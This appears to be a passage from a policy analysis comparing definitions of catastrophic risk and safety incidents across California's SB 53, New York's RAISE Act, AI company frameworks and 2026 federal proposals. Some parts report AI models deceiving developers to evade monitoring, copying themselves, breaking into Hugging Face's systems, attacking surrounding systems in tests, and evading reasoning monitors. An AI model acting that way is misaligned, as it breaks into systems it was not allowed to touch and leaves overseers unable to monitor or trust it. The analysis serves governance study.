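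The definition doesn't set a period for the risk either. A 1% chance each year becomes almost 10% over ten years, if the years are independent. Similarly, if a company has ten models, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one of them does is almost 10%. The definition refers to "a frontier model", which suggests that developers should assess models one at a time. The company would then report ten separate 1% risks rather than the combined risk the public faces.

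It is also unclear whether "catastrophic risk" in SB 53 means the risk before or after safeguards. The definition concerns the risk from a developer's actual deployment, and good safeguards lower that risk. But the developer's framework has to cover "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and a model keeps a capability even when a filter blocks its use. SB 53 has no equivalent of the "even if" clause that settled this point in the federal order.

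The vagueness of "material" matters little for the frameworks, because each developer sets its own capability thresholds and can explain what it regards as material. It causes problems when someone has to apply the term without having chosen its meaning. If a company announces that its model poses no catastrophic risk after its own staff estimated a 2% chance of a disaster, SB 53 does not make clear whether the announcement was false. The law does excuse statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, which would help a company that had used a sensible cutoff.

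Employees are in a worse position. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing critical safety incidents if they have reasonable cause to believe that their employer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. An engineer who believes the 2% figure would have to guess whether 2% is material, and then whether the danger is specific and substantial. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that these terms are subjective and leave "room for differing interpretations". They were speaking for employers, but the objection applies more strongly to the engineer, who could lose her job. Her claim to protection would be stronger if she could point to a breach of SB 53 itself, because the law also protects reports of violations.

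### Counting people, money and incidents

The threshold for people appears to combine deaths and serious injuries, so 30 people killed and 25 seriously injured would be enough. It doesn't combine casualties with property damage, so an attack that killed exactly 50 people and did $900 million of damage would meet neither threshold. SB 53 does not define "serious injury", so it could be unclear whether a chemical attack that left hundreds of people with breathing problems for a week would qualify.

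For property, the number of incidents matters as much as the total loss. If a model acting without supervision carries out one cyberattack that destroys $1.1 billion of property, the loss exceeds the threshold. If it defrauds 10,000 people of $200,000 each, the total is $2 billion, but each fraud looks like a separate incident, far below the threshold.

A prosecutor could argue that the frauds were one incident if a single copy of the model had committed them all over one weekend. This might work, because the law does not define "incident". But the July draft of the bill referred to a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which would have easily covered the frauds. The legislature removed the last five words, and courts often treat such a deletion as deliberate.

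"Property" includes intangible property, so stolen cryptocurrency or destroyed data should count. A fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not. If a cyberattack did $300 million of damage to a bank's systems and wiped $5 billion off its market value, only the $300 million would count. The exclusion is sensible because a rumour can wipe billions off a company's market value. It is unclear whether other economic losses, such as lost trade, are "loss of property". An attack that closed a port for two weeks might break only $50 million of equipment but cost businesses $2 billion in lost trade.

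SB 1047 adjusted its damage threshold for inflation, but SB 53 fixes its threshold at $1 billion. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what about $744 million buys now, so the definition will gradually cover smaller disasters.

### What the exclusions remove

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information a model outputs if that information is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model, so a toxin recipe copied from a textbook doesn't count. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 does not limit this exclusion to what an "ordinary person" could find, so it covers a fact in a public archive even if only a specialist would know where to look.

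The words "substantially similar form" narrow the exclusion for public information. If a model combined steps for growing a pathogen that were scattered across 40 scientific papers into one clear set of instructions, the exclusion probably wouldn't apply, because only the individual facts were already public.

The comparison leaves out other foundation models, so a developer can't defend its model by arguing that competitors' models already explain the same weapon. This avoids the moving baseline that weakens marginal-risk tests. The rule will become harder to apply as people publish chatbot output, because a website that posts instructions a model wrote is not a foundation model, even though the information came from one.

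Lawful activity of the federal government is also excluded, which presumably covers military and intelligence uses. The exclusion does not cover state or foreign governments. It is less clear whether it applies when a developer tests a model for weapons-related skills under a federal contract, since the developer is not the government.

The remaining exclusion covers harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute" to the harm. This adds almost nothing, because the main definition already requires a material contribution, though it may reassure companies whose models run inside other firms' products.

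### "Critical safety incident"

SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" once one has happened, whereas a catastrophic risk is something that might happen.

The first is unauthorized access to a model's weights, or changing or stealing them, if this results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied a leading model's weights, the developer would not have to report it under this heading until someone was injured or killed. Under the EU's Code of Practice, the developer would have to report the theft itself within five days.

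Developers must also report harm "resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". Suppose a model helps someone release a nerve agent in a station. The attack could have killed hundreds, but most of the agent fails to disperse and three people die. The wording allows one reading in which the risk materialized on a small scale, and another in which it never materialized because fewer than 51 people were hurt. Requiring a report would fit the purpose of the law better, because officials would want to know about an attack that could have killed hundreds.

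Loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and a single injury is enough. SB 53 doesn't define "loss of control", so the term could cover anything from a model copying itself to another company's servers to a robot arm ignoring a stop command.

The last kind requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The final phrase is awkward, because a risk must already be material to count as catastrophic. If an act of deception shows that the chance of a disaster is 0.01% and not 0.001%, the risk has grown tenfold, but if 0.01% is still immaterial, neither figure counts as a catastrophic risk.

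Developers must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The whistleblower part of SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incident" slightly differently from the rest of the law. It refers to foundation models instead of frontier models, so an employee of a frontier developer can report dangers from one of its smaller models. It also counts theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if the theft leads only to property damage. A summary that quotes one definition of either term for both purposes will therefore misstate the other.

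### From 100 deaths to 50

When the Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed the bill for a hearing on July 16, 2025, the threshold was more than 100 deaths or serious injuries. The committee said that this captured "only the most dire situations". By September 5, the figure had dropped to 50.

The committee's September analysis lists 13 changes as narrowing the bill, including a lower maximum fine and the removal of independent audits. The new casualty figure of 50, which widened the bill, is not on the list, and the analysis gives no reason for choosing it. It might have been a concession to the bill's supporters for the loss of the audits, but this is a guess.

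The July draft defined "dangerous capability" separately and required the harm to involve one. The final bill moved the list of these capabilities into the definition of catastrophic risk and narrowed the entry on cyberattacks. The July list included a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack", while the final list covers only cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang directed a model step by step through an attack that did $3 billion of damage, the July draft would have covered it, but SB 53 would not. This probably matters more than the change from 100 people to 50, because directing a model is an obvious way to use it in an attack.

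The July draft directly named capabilities, which a developer can test for in a laboratory. SB 53 instead describes an incident in which a model does something harmful, so a developer has to work out which capabilities would make that incident possible. The framework duty partly addresses this by requiring thresholds for dangerous capabilities, though each developer writes its own.

The July draft also gave risk a small role in determining which models were covered. It applied to all the foundation models of a developer that had trained at least one with more than 10^26 operations, but the developer could explain in its safety protocol why some of them did "not pose material catastrophic risks". The bill dropped this exemption once it covered only models above the compute threshold. It also dropped a duty to explain the decision to deploy a model that would pose a catastrophic risk.

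Both analyses present the definition as a response to the California report of June 2025, which advised policymakers to focus on marginal risk compared with older tools such as search engines. The committee argued that each item on the list would once have required an expert. That is a good reason for including those items and excluding public information, but not for choosing any particular number of deaths.

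The final bill included a threshold for developer size, although the report had warned that thresholds based on general features of a company could miss important developers. The July amendments set the threshold at $100 million in revenue to spare smaller start-ups, and the September version raised it to $500 million. The Chamber of Commerce and its allies quoted the report's warning and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small firm with a powerful model. They wanted the bill to focus on "model risk, not developer size", which would have brought back the circular test that SB 53 avoids.

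### New York's move from "critical harm"

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025. The version in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) drew more on SB 1047 than on SB 53. It used the term "critical harm" and covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, as well as some smaller models trained on a frontier model's output. Its central rule banned large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm.

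"Critical harm" is defined by its outcome, not its probability. The ban addressed probability through the word "unreasonable", under which a court could weigh the danger against the model's benefits and the cost of precautions. SB 53 includes probability in its definition of "catastrophic risk", through the word "material". Neither word has a numerical threshold, but a company that misjudged whether a risk was "unreasonable" could have faced a fine of $10 million, or $30 million for a repeat violation, and a court order to stop.

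| | SB 53 draft, July 2025 | RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | 100 or more | More than 50 |
| Damage | More than $1 billion | At least $1 billion | More than $1 billion |
| One event required? | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | No | One incident |
| Weapons | Expert-level assistance | Creation or use | Expert-level assistance |
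| Cyberattacks | Conducting or assisting | Only as an autonomous crime | Only without meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes, if a human did them | Extortion, theft, serious or violent felonies | Any that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence | Murder, assault, extortion, theft |
| Evading control | Listed | Not listed | Listed |

New York's first text had no single-incident rule, so the 10,000 frauds would have counted under it if no human had meaningfully intervened. But it was stricter about causation. If another person inflicted the harm, the developer's activities had to be a "substantial factor", the person's conduct had to be a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence, and the developer had to have been able to prevent or reduce the harm by reasonable means. The amended law dropped this passage, as Gluck points out, and left only "materially contribute". The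 old wording would have given a developer a much better defence if terrorists misused its model.

Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She signed it on December 19, 2025, after legislators agreed to pass a second law amending it. In her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity".

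That was a fair description of the ban on unreasonable risk. California's wording is more specific about what a model has to do, but not about how likely a disaster must be. The amendment reduced the burden of uncertainty on companies mainly by removing the ban.

The amending bill, introduced in the New York Senate in January (New York State Senate, 2026), repeals and replaces the original article. Its definitions of "catastrophic risk", including the exclusions, and "critical safety incident" match California's almost word for word. According to Pozza, Scott and White (2026), the second chamber passed the amendment on March 11. Hochul signed it on March 27, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

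The original act was due to take effect 90 days after it became law, on about March 19. For roughly a week, New York may therefore have formally banned deploying models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that legislators at first could not accept such a "significant weakening", and their leaders then won back some of what the governor wanted to remove. New York developers will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services. But the maximum fines fell to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

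Illinois followed with a frontier-model law of its own, SB 315.

### A shared definition and an untested number

A strong practical argument for using one definition in several states is that a developer can assess a model once, against one list of dangers, and use the result in both California and New York. If New York had kept its first text, the developer would have needed one analysis for a fraud campaign that counted as critical harm in New York and another explaining why it was not a catastrophic risk in California. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed similar laws in two large states, although OpenAI still preferred a single national standard.

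The state laws can differ in effect even where their wording is identical. Pozza and colleagues regard the amended RAISE Act as "another unique state standard", partly because of its 72-hour deadline. Courts in one state also don't have to follow another state's reading of the same phrase, and some of the words mean different things in each state. In California, a person can commit assault by trying to injure someone and failing, while New York's basic crime of assault requires an actual injury. New York's criminal code also mostly uses "larceny" where California's uses "theft". Neither state's AI law specifies which state's crimes a court should apply when deciding whether a model's conduct would be a crime if a human had done the same thing.

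The argument against convergence is that the states copied a threshold before anyone had used it. Hochul signed the RAISE Act 13 days before SB 53 took effect, and the deal to adopt California's language was already in place. No developer had yet filed a report under the definition, and no court had interpreted it. If 50 people turns out to be a poor threshold, or "a single incident" excludes the attacks that matter most, each state will have to correct the same mistake separately.

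The casualty threshold is probably the least of these worries. No capability test that developers run distinguishes a model that could help kill 45 people from one that could help kill 55, and an engineered pandemic would exceed any of the proposed thresholds. The figure would matter most after a medium-sized disaster, when officials had to decide whether a developer should have planned for that kind of harm. Copying the list of conduct matters more because the list affects every assessment, especially because it omits cyberattacks with a human in charge.

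Critics have also objected to other jurisdictions adopting the rest of SB 53 along with its definition. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that officials would have to rely on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce it. This makes the vagueness of "material" harder to resolve, because companies rarely have to defend their reading of the word.

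### Who can revise the terms

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. These definitions determine which developers the law covers. The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law applies to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft would have let the attorney general change the definition of a large developer by regulation.

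The definitions that the department must review do not include "catastrophic risk". The legislature can change the figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but no official is responsible for assessing whether they work. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish annual anonymized summaries of incident reports, which might show how developers interpret "catastrophic risk". The office has only a narrow power to make regulations under SB 53, mainly to accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of the state's own.

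New York gave its new office broader powers. The office can adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the law and can consider additional reporting requirements. From 2028 it must also publish an annual report with any recommended updates to the law, which could include a change to the casualty figure. The office could plausibly issue a rule or guidance on when a risk is "material", for example by telling developers to assess any disaster with an estimated chance above one in a thousand. Such a rule would bind companies only in New York, but a company that writes one framework for both states would probably follow it in California too.

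## How AI companies define severe and catastrophic harm in their own rules

SB 53 requires large developers to publish thresholds for dangerous capabilities but lets each company write its own. Sixteen leading companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI, had already made a similar promise in May 2024, when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They agreed to publish the thresholds at which "severe" risks from a model would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

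The Seoul commitments set no numerical threshold for "severe", and whether a risk is "intolerable" depends on safeguards as well as the size of the harm. Two companies could agree that a model might help someone kill 5,000 people, and one could still release it because it trusted its filters. In its progress report before the next summit, in Paris, OpenAI (2025) pointed to its Preparedness Framework, which it had first published five months before the Seoul summit.

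### Thousands of deaths, or fifty

That first version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, defines "catastrophic risk" as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or the "severe harm or death of many individuals", but gives no number for "many". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), instead uses the term "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of "thousands of people" or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The change of term did not lower the financial threshold, although "severe" is milder than "catastrophic" in everyday English.

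Anthropic used almost the same figures in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, giving thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.2, describes the original policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models "capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) rewrote the policy as version 3.0 and still called it a voluntary framework for "catastrophic risks".

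Anthropic's capability levels now show more clearly what harm it has in mind. CB-1 covers significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19. COVID-19 killed millions of people, so CB-2 describes much greater harm than OpenAI's "thousands".

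Some other companies set no casualty figure. Google DeepMind built its Frontier Safety Framework around "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm, but the September 2025 version does not quantify "severe". In its February 2025 framework, Meta started from catastrophic outcomes and worked back to the abilities that would make them possible. Microsoft, in its framework from the same month, rated dangerous capabilities from low to critical. xAI, by contrast, focused in August 2025 on misuse that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, the same figures as in the July 2025 draft of SB 53.

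| Text | People | Money |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss |
| Anthropic's first policy (2023) | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, version 2 (2025) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage |
| xAI's framework (August 2025) | More than 100 killed | More than $1 billion in damage |

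If "thousands" means at least 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is about 40 times California's for the number of people harmed and 200 times for financial damage. A chemical attack that killed 300 people would be well above California's threshold but well below OpenAI's.

OpenAI's definition is broader in two ways. It counts economic damage, while California's SB 53 counts only damaged or lost property. If a cyberattack shut down a country's power grid for weeks and cost $300 billion in lost output but broke little equipment, it would meet OpenAI's definition but might not meet SB 53's. OpenAI also doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident, as SB 53 does.

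OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the worst risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety work covers smaller harms. The gap also matters less than it appears from the figures, because OpenAI decides whether a model needs safeguards by looking at what the model can do, not by counting expected deaths.

### From a severity word to a test

OpenAI first chooses which kinds of capability to track. A capability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must also be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it in the same way with older tools, such as those of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.

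The "net new" condition is a version of the marginal-risk test that NTIA used for open models, but its baseline is fixed at 2021, so small increases from one release to the next still add up.

OpenAI decided that persuasion did not meet its criteria and removed it from the framework in 2025. According to Fortune (2025), the company said it would instead rely on its terms of service, which restrict political campaigning and lobbying, and on monitoring for violations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that persuasion needs a response from society as a whole but wrote that this "does not get OpenAI off the hook". He also cited a recommendation from OpenAI's own model o3 to restore persuasion as at least a research category. The framework's first version had included a Critical level for a model that could convince almost anyone to act on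 a belief that went against their natural interest. That ability seems capable of causing severe harm, although the harm would probably be gradual and difficult to measure.

For each of the three categories that remain, OpenAI describes how severe harm might happen and sets two capability levels. High capabilities significantly increase an existing danger, and a model that has them needs safeguards before release. Critical capabilities create a new kind of danger "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI requires safeguards while it is still developing the model. (OpenAI's "Critical" is a level of ability, unrelated to the "critical harm" of SB 1047.)

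| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable security flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a high-level goal |
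| AI self-improvement | Equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every OpenAI researcher | Fully automates AI research, for example by cutting the time needed for a generation of progress to a fifth of what it was in 2024, for several months |

None of these levels includes a number of deaths. A model that helped a novice make a known chemical weapon would be High even if the most likely attack would kill 30 people. The self-improvement levels don't mention victims. For those levels, OpenAI is concerned that new abilities could appear faster than people can check them, which might eventually lead to any kind of disaster.

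The last step is to evaluate the model. For biological weapons, OpenAI tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at five stages, from the initial idea to the release of the agent, including help with laboratory problems. OpenAI uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals, and gives that version the best available tools. It treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

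Each automated test has a score that suggests the model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the scores and can ask for further work, such as laboratory studies or tests by outside experts. The group then makes a "holistic judgment" rather than relying on the scores alone, and the company's leadership can accept or reject its recommendations.

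A numerical capability threshold can also be unclear. Anthropic had defined a threshold for AI research as AI doubling the rate of progress, and it clarified the definition in April 2026 after readers asked about it (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the clarification did not significantly change the policy's substance.

### How OpenAI designated Astra as Critical

OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. On August 7 it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model called Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements.

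On September 1, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026), the first of its models to reach that level. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known security flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the answers might have been in the training data, so it built another test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also used two previously unknown flaws.

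Experts then tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built a browser attack that could take over the host computer when someone opened a web file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

This is strong evidence of dangerous ability, but it doesn't clearly meet the threshold as written. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions. OpenAI's description of Astra follows the first, which requires exploits in "many" critical systems, but the published examples come from browser software and one operating system. The second condition, new kinds of attack carried out from only a high-level goal, doesn't require many systems, so the browser attack might meet it if the strategy was new and nobody guided Astra. OpenAI also paraphrased the first condition loosely, leaving out "of all severity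 levels" and changing "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". If Astra needs a person to choose its targets and correct it twice a day, it could satisfy the paraphrase but perhaps not the original.

OpenAI probably chose the safer reading. The first condition is so demanding that a company relying on it and reading it literally could have waited until the model had broken into dozens of systems. The designation also delayed a valuable product, so OpenAI had little commercial reason to exaggerate.

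But the same loose wording had allowed the opposite argument in July, after other OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who thought that, on a plain reading, those models had already met the Critical threshold, because they had worked independently for a weekend and combined several unknown flaws. Fortune also reported that the phrase "of all severity levels" left room for dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question about whether the models had met the threshold. In its August 7 announcement, OpenAI said it had assessed its previous models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High.

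At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, but continued some Astra training and testing under the strictest controls. The large run restarted on August 28, four days before the designation.

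Whether this complied with the rule depends on when Astra "reached" the level and on what counts as having "specified" safeguards. If Astra reached the level only on September 1, the rule did not apply in August. But OpenAI has said that it sometimes treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule out that it has, and by that standard the rule applied from August 7. OpenAI listed new controls that day and could argue that the list was enough to specify the safeguards. A critic could answer that nobody can tell whether a list meets the Critical standard until the company has written the standard down.

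In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it would update its Preparedness Framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It was still rewriting the framework on August 18, 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, after concluding that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework gives no number for this either. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Other layers, such as software that scans conversations, would have to catch the remaining 8.5%. OpenAI also gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities at first.

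The evidence on whether Astra would cause harm on its own was mixed. OpenAI gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol very hard hacking tasks and a tempting opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling the reasoning that monitors read, and that it could sometimes evade the monitors when told to. Readers who accept these results could still disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

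In November OpenAI gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for professional security work. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that the model helped build working exploits for 948 flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. OpenAI offered the model only to vetted customers.

### The statutory term in a separate document

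OpenAI kept its own definition of severe harm rather than changing it to match SB 53. On May 28, 2026, it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its duties under SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework would remain the foundation for managing the most serious risks, including through practices that go beyond the law.

The new document uses "systemic risk" to cover both "catastrophic risk" under California law and "systemic risk" under EU law. Its definition covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model contributes materially to a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in property damage or losses. SB 53's threshold is similar but also counts serious injuries. An attack that killed 20 people and seriously injured 400 would therefore exceed SB 53's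 threshold but not the document's figure of 50 deaths.

The word "including" may fill this gap, because it extends the definition to other risks of "severe harm". But the section that defines systemic risk doesn't explain what "severe harm" means. If it has the same meaning as in the Preparedness Framework, 420 victims would be too few to qualify. OpenAI still has to follow the statute's definition whatever its own document contains, so the omission would matter mainly if staff used the shorter version to decide which scenarios to study.

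In other respects the document covers more than SB 53. OpenAI's "cyber offense" category includes any large, sophisticated attack that a model helps malicious people carry out, not only the unsupervised attacks on California's list. The document also covers harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code requires and California's definition omits.

OpenAI connects these legal terms to its existing capability levels. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, Tier 2 is largely the old High level, and Tier 3 repeats the wording of Critical almost exactly. Astra's designation therefore implies that it also reached Tier 3. The document sets no tiers for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI calls its approach to that risk "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release works better than testing beforehand. The EU's Code calls for measurable tiers for harmful manipulation, but OpenAI describes the document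 as a public summary for EU purposes, so its full framework may contain more.

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the framework it publishes under the law, and OpenAI has named the Frontier Governance Framework as that document. Its rules on risk tiers and mitigation don't require OpenAI to "halt further development", and they allow it to keep developing a model if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The halt rule is in OpenAI's other document, so if OpenAI broke it, California's attorney general would probably struggle to fine the company for breaching its SB 53 framework. The attorney general could point out that OpenAI describes the two documents as jointly setting out its practices, but that would be a weaker case than a breach of the named document.

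Anthropic made a similar split, publishing a separate compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and keeping its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. This arrangement has safety as well as legal advantages, since a company may promise less if it can be fined for breaking any ambitious promise. But the public has to read two documents to learn what the company will do, and the stricter one may be harder to enforce.

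### Who should set the thresholds

Critics object that the companies assess their own models. After the Astra announcement, the Michael Dukakis Institute described "Critical" as "OpenAI's threshold, on OpenAI's scale, assessed by OpenAI". It praised the company for disclosing facts against its own interest, but complained that outsiders could not tell how the rating compared with another developer's. A government that learned of one Critical model and one model at CB-2 could not tell which was more dangerous.

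Another criticism concerns how much the thresholds commit a company to. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a response to the 2025 version, calls the High level for cybersecurity vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for safeguards against misuse. Astra's test results are public, but it is still impossible to tell from the framework whether 91.5% was a pass.

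OpenAI can also relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. It must first confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. OpenAI itself decides whether it has met these conditions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.1, also has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

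The companies' best argument for setting their own thresholds is that they know their models better than anyone else. OpenAI could run Astra without its usual refusals, watch its reasoning and repeat the tests within days. A legislature writing a cyber threshold in 2023 would probably have chosen a benchmark that models have since mastered. Published thresholds also let outsiders check a company's decisions against its own rules, as Fortune did in July.

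This reply is a good argument for letting companies design the tests, but a weaker one for letting them decide how much danger the public should accept, because knowing how a model works doesn't settle whether a 1% chance of 2,000 deaths is tolerable. Outside checks are also limited while the company chooses which evidence to publish. Independent testing helps, and Anthropic's policy now has rules for selecting outside reviewers of its risk reports and giving them access. OpenAI promises outside evaluation of a model's capabilities when it thinks a release needs deeper testing and when such evaluation is "available and feasible".

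By late 2026 OpenAI was calling for common capability thresholds across the industry, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Common thresholds would make companies' ratings comparable, but perplexity measures general ability, so it would not show which of two equally advanced models was better at hacking into a power station.

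## Federal definitions proposed in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, months before OpenAI called for common capability thresholds. The order introduced the term "covered frontier model", and with it the federal government set out to create a secret threshold for hacking ability. Members of Congress then proposed public definitions. The most detailed of their summer bills borrowed the term "catastrophic risk" from California and used it in a new way, as grounds for stopping a model.

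### A threshold that developers cannot read

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process". The process must measure the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA director makes this determination after consulting other officials.

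The definition gives no figure for compute or parameters and does not mention deaths or money. Of the two hypothetical models in the first section, the large one trained without biology data could qualify if it was good at hacking, but the small virus-prediction model could not. The order also drops the 2023 order's requirement that a model be trained on broad data, so a narrow hacking tool could count as a "frontier model" if it scored well enough.

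Under the order's voluntary framework, developers can ask the government whether a model in development meets the threshold. They can also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help select those partners. The order states that nothing in its section on the framework authorizes a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also directs officials to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models, where appropriate, to defend their systems.

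There are decent reasons to keep the threshold secret. A published test would show foreign governments which kinds of attack the NSA considers most serious, and a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. Secret test questions are also less likely to leak into training data.

Developers can't read the threshold, so they can't check their own models against it. They have to ask the government, and the order provides for sharing assessments only "as appropriate". Outsiders can't tell whether the threshold is too high, or whether a covered frontier model is more or less dangerous than one OpenAI rates Critical. The order also creates no legal rights, so a company that thought the NSA had misjudged its model could not sue under it.

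The lack of notice does little harm while the designation triggers no mandatory requirements. It would do much more harm if Congress attached duties to the designation, or if companies came to believe they needed the government's approval. By December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described approval before release as in effect the administration's current approach. If that is right, the framework is less voluntary in practice than its text implies.

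The government also showed in June that it could act without a definition, when it suspended two Anthropic models under export controls. Anthropic could not have foreseen this from Executive Order 14409, which authorizes no suspensions and applies a secret test. A company in that position can't argue that its model falls outside the statutory category, because no such category exists.

### How the FRONTIER Act changes California's wording

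Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on July 23. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill grew out of their June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state rules for three years.

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so coverage doesn't depend on how the bill words risk. It sets developers' duties by their financial size. All developers must publish basic reports and disclose critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit, and very large ones must hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards are adequate.

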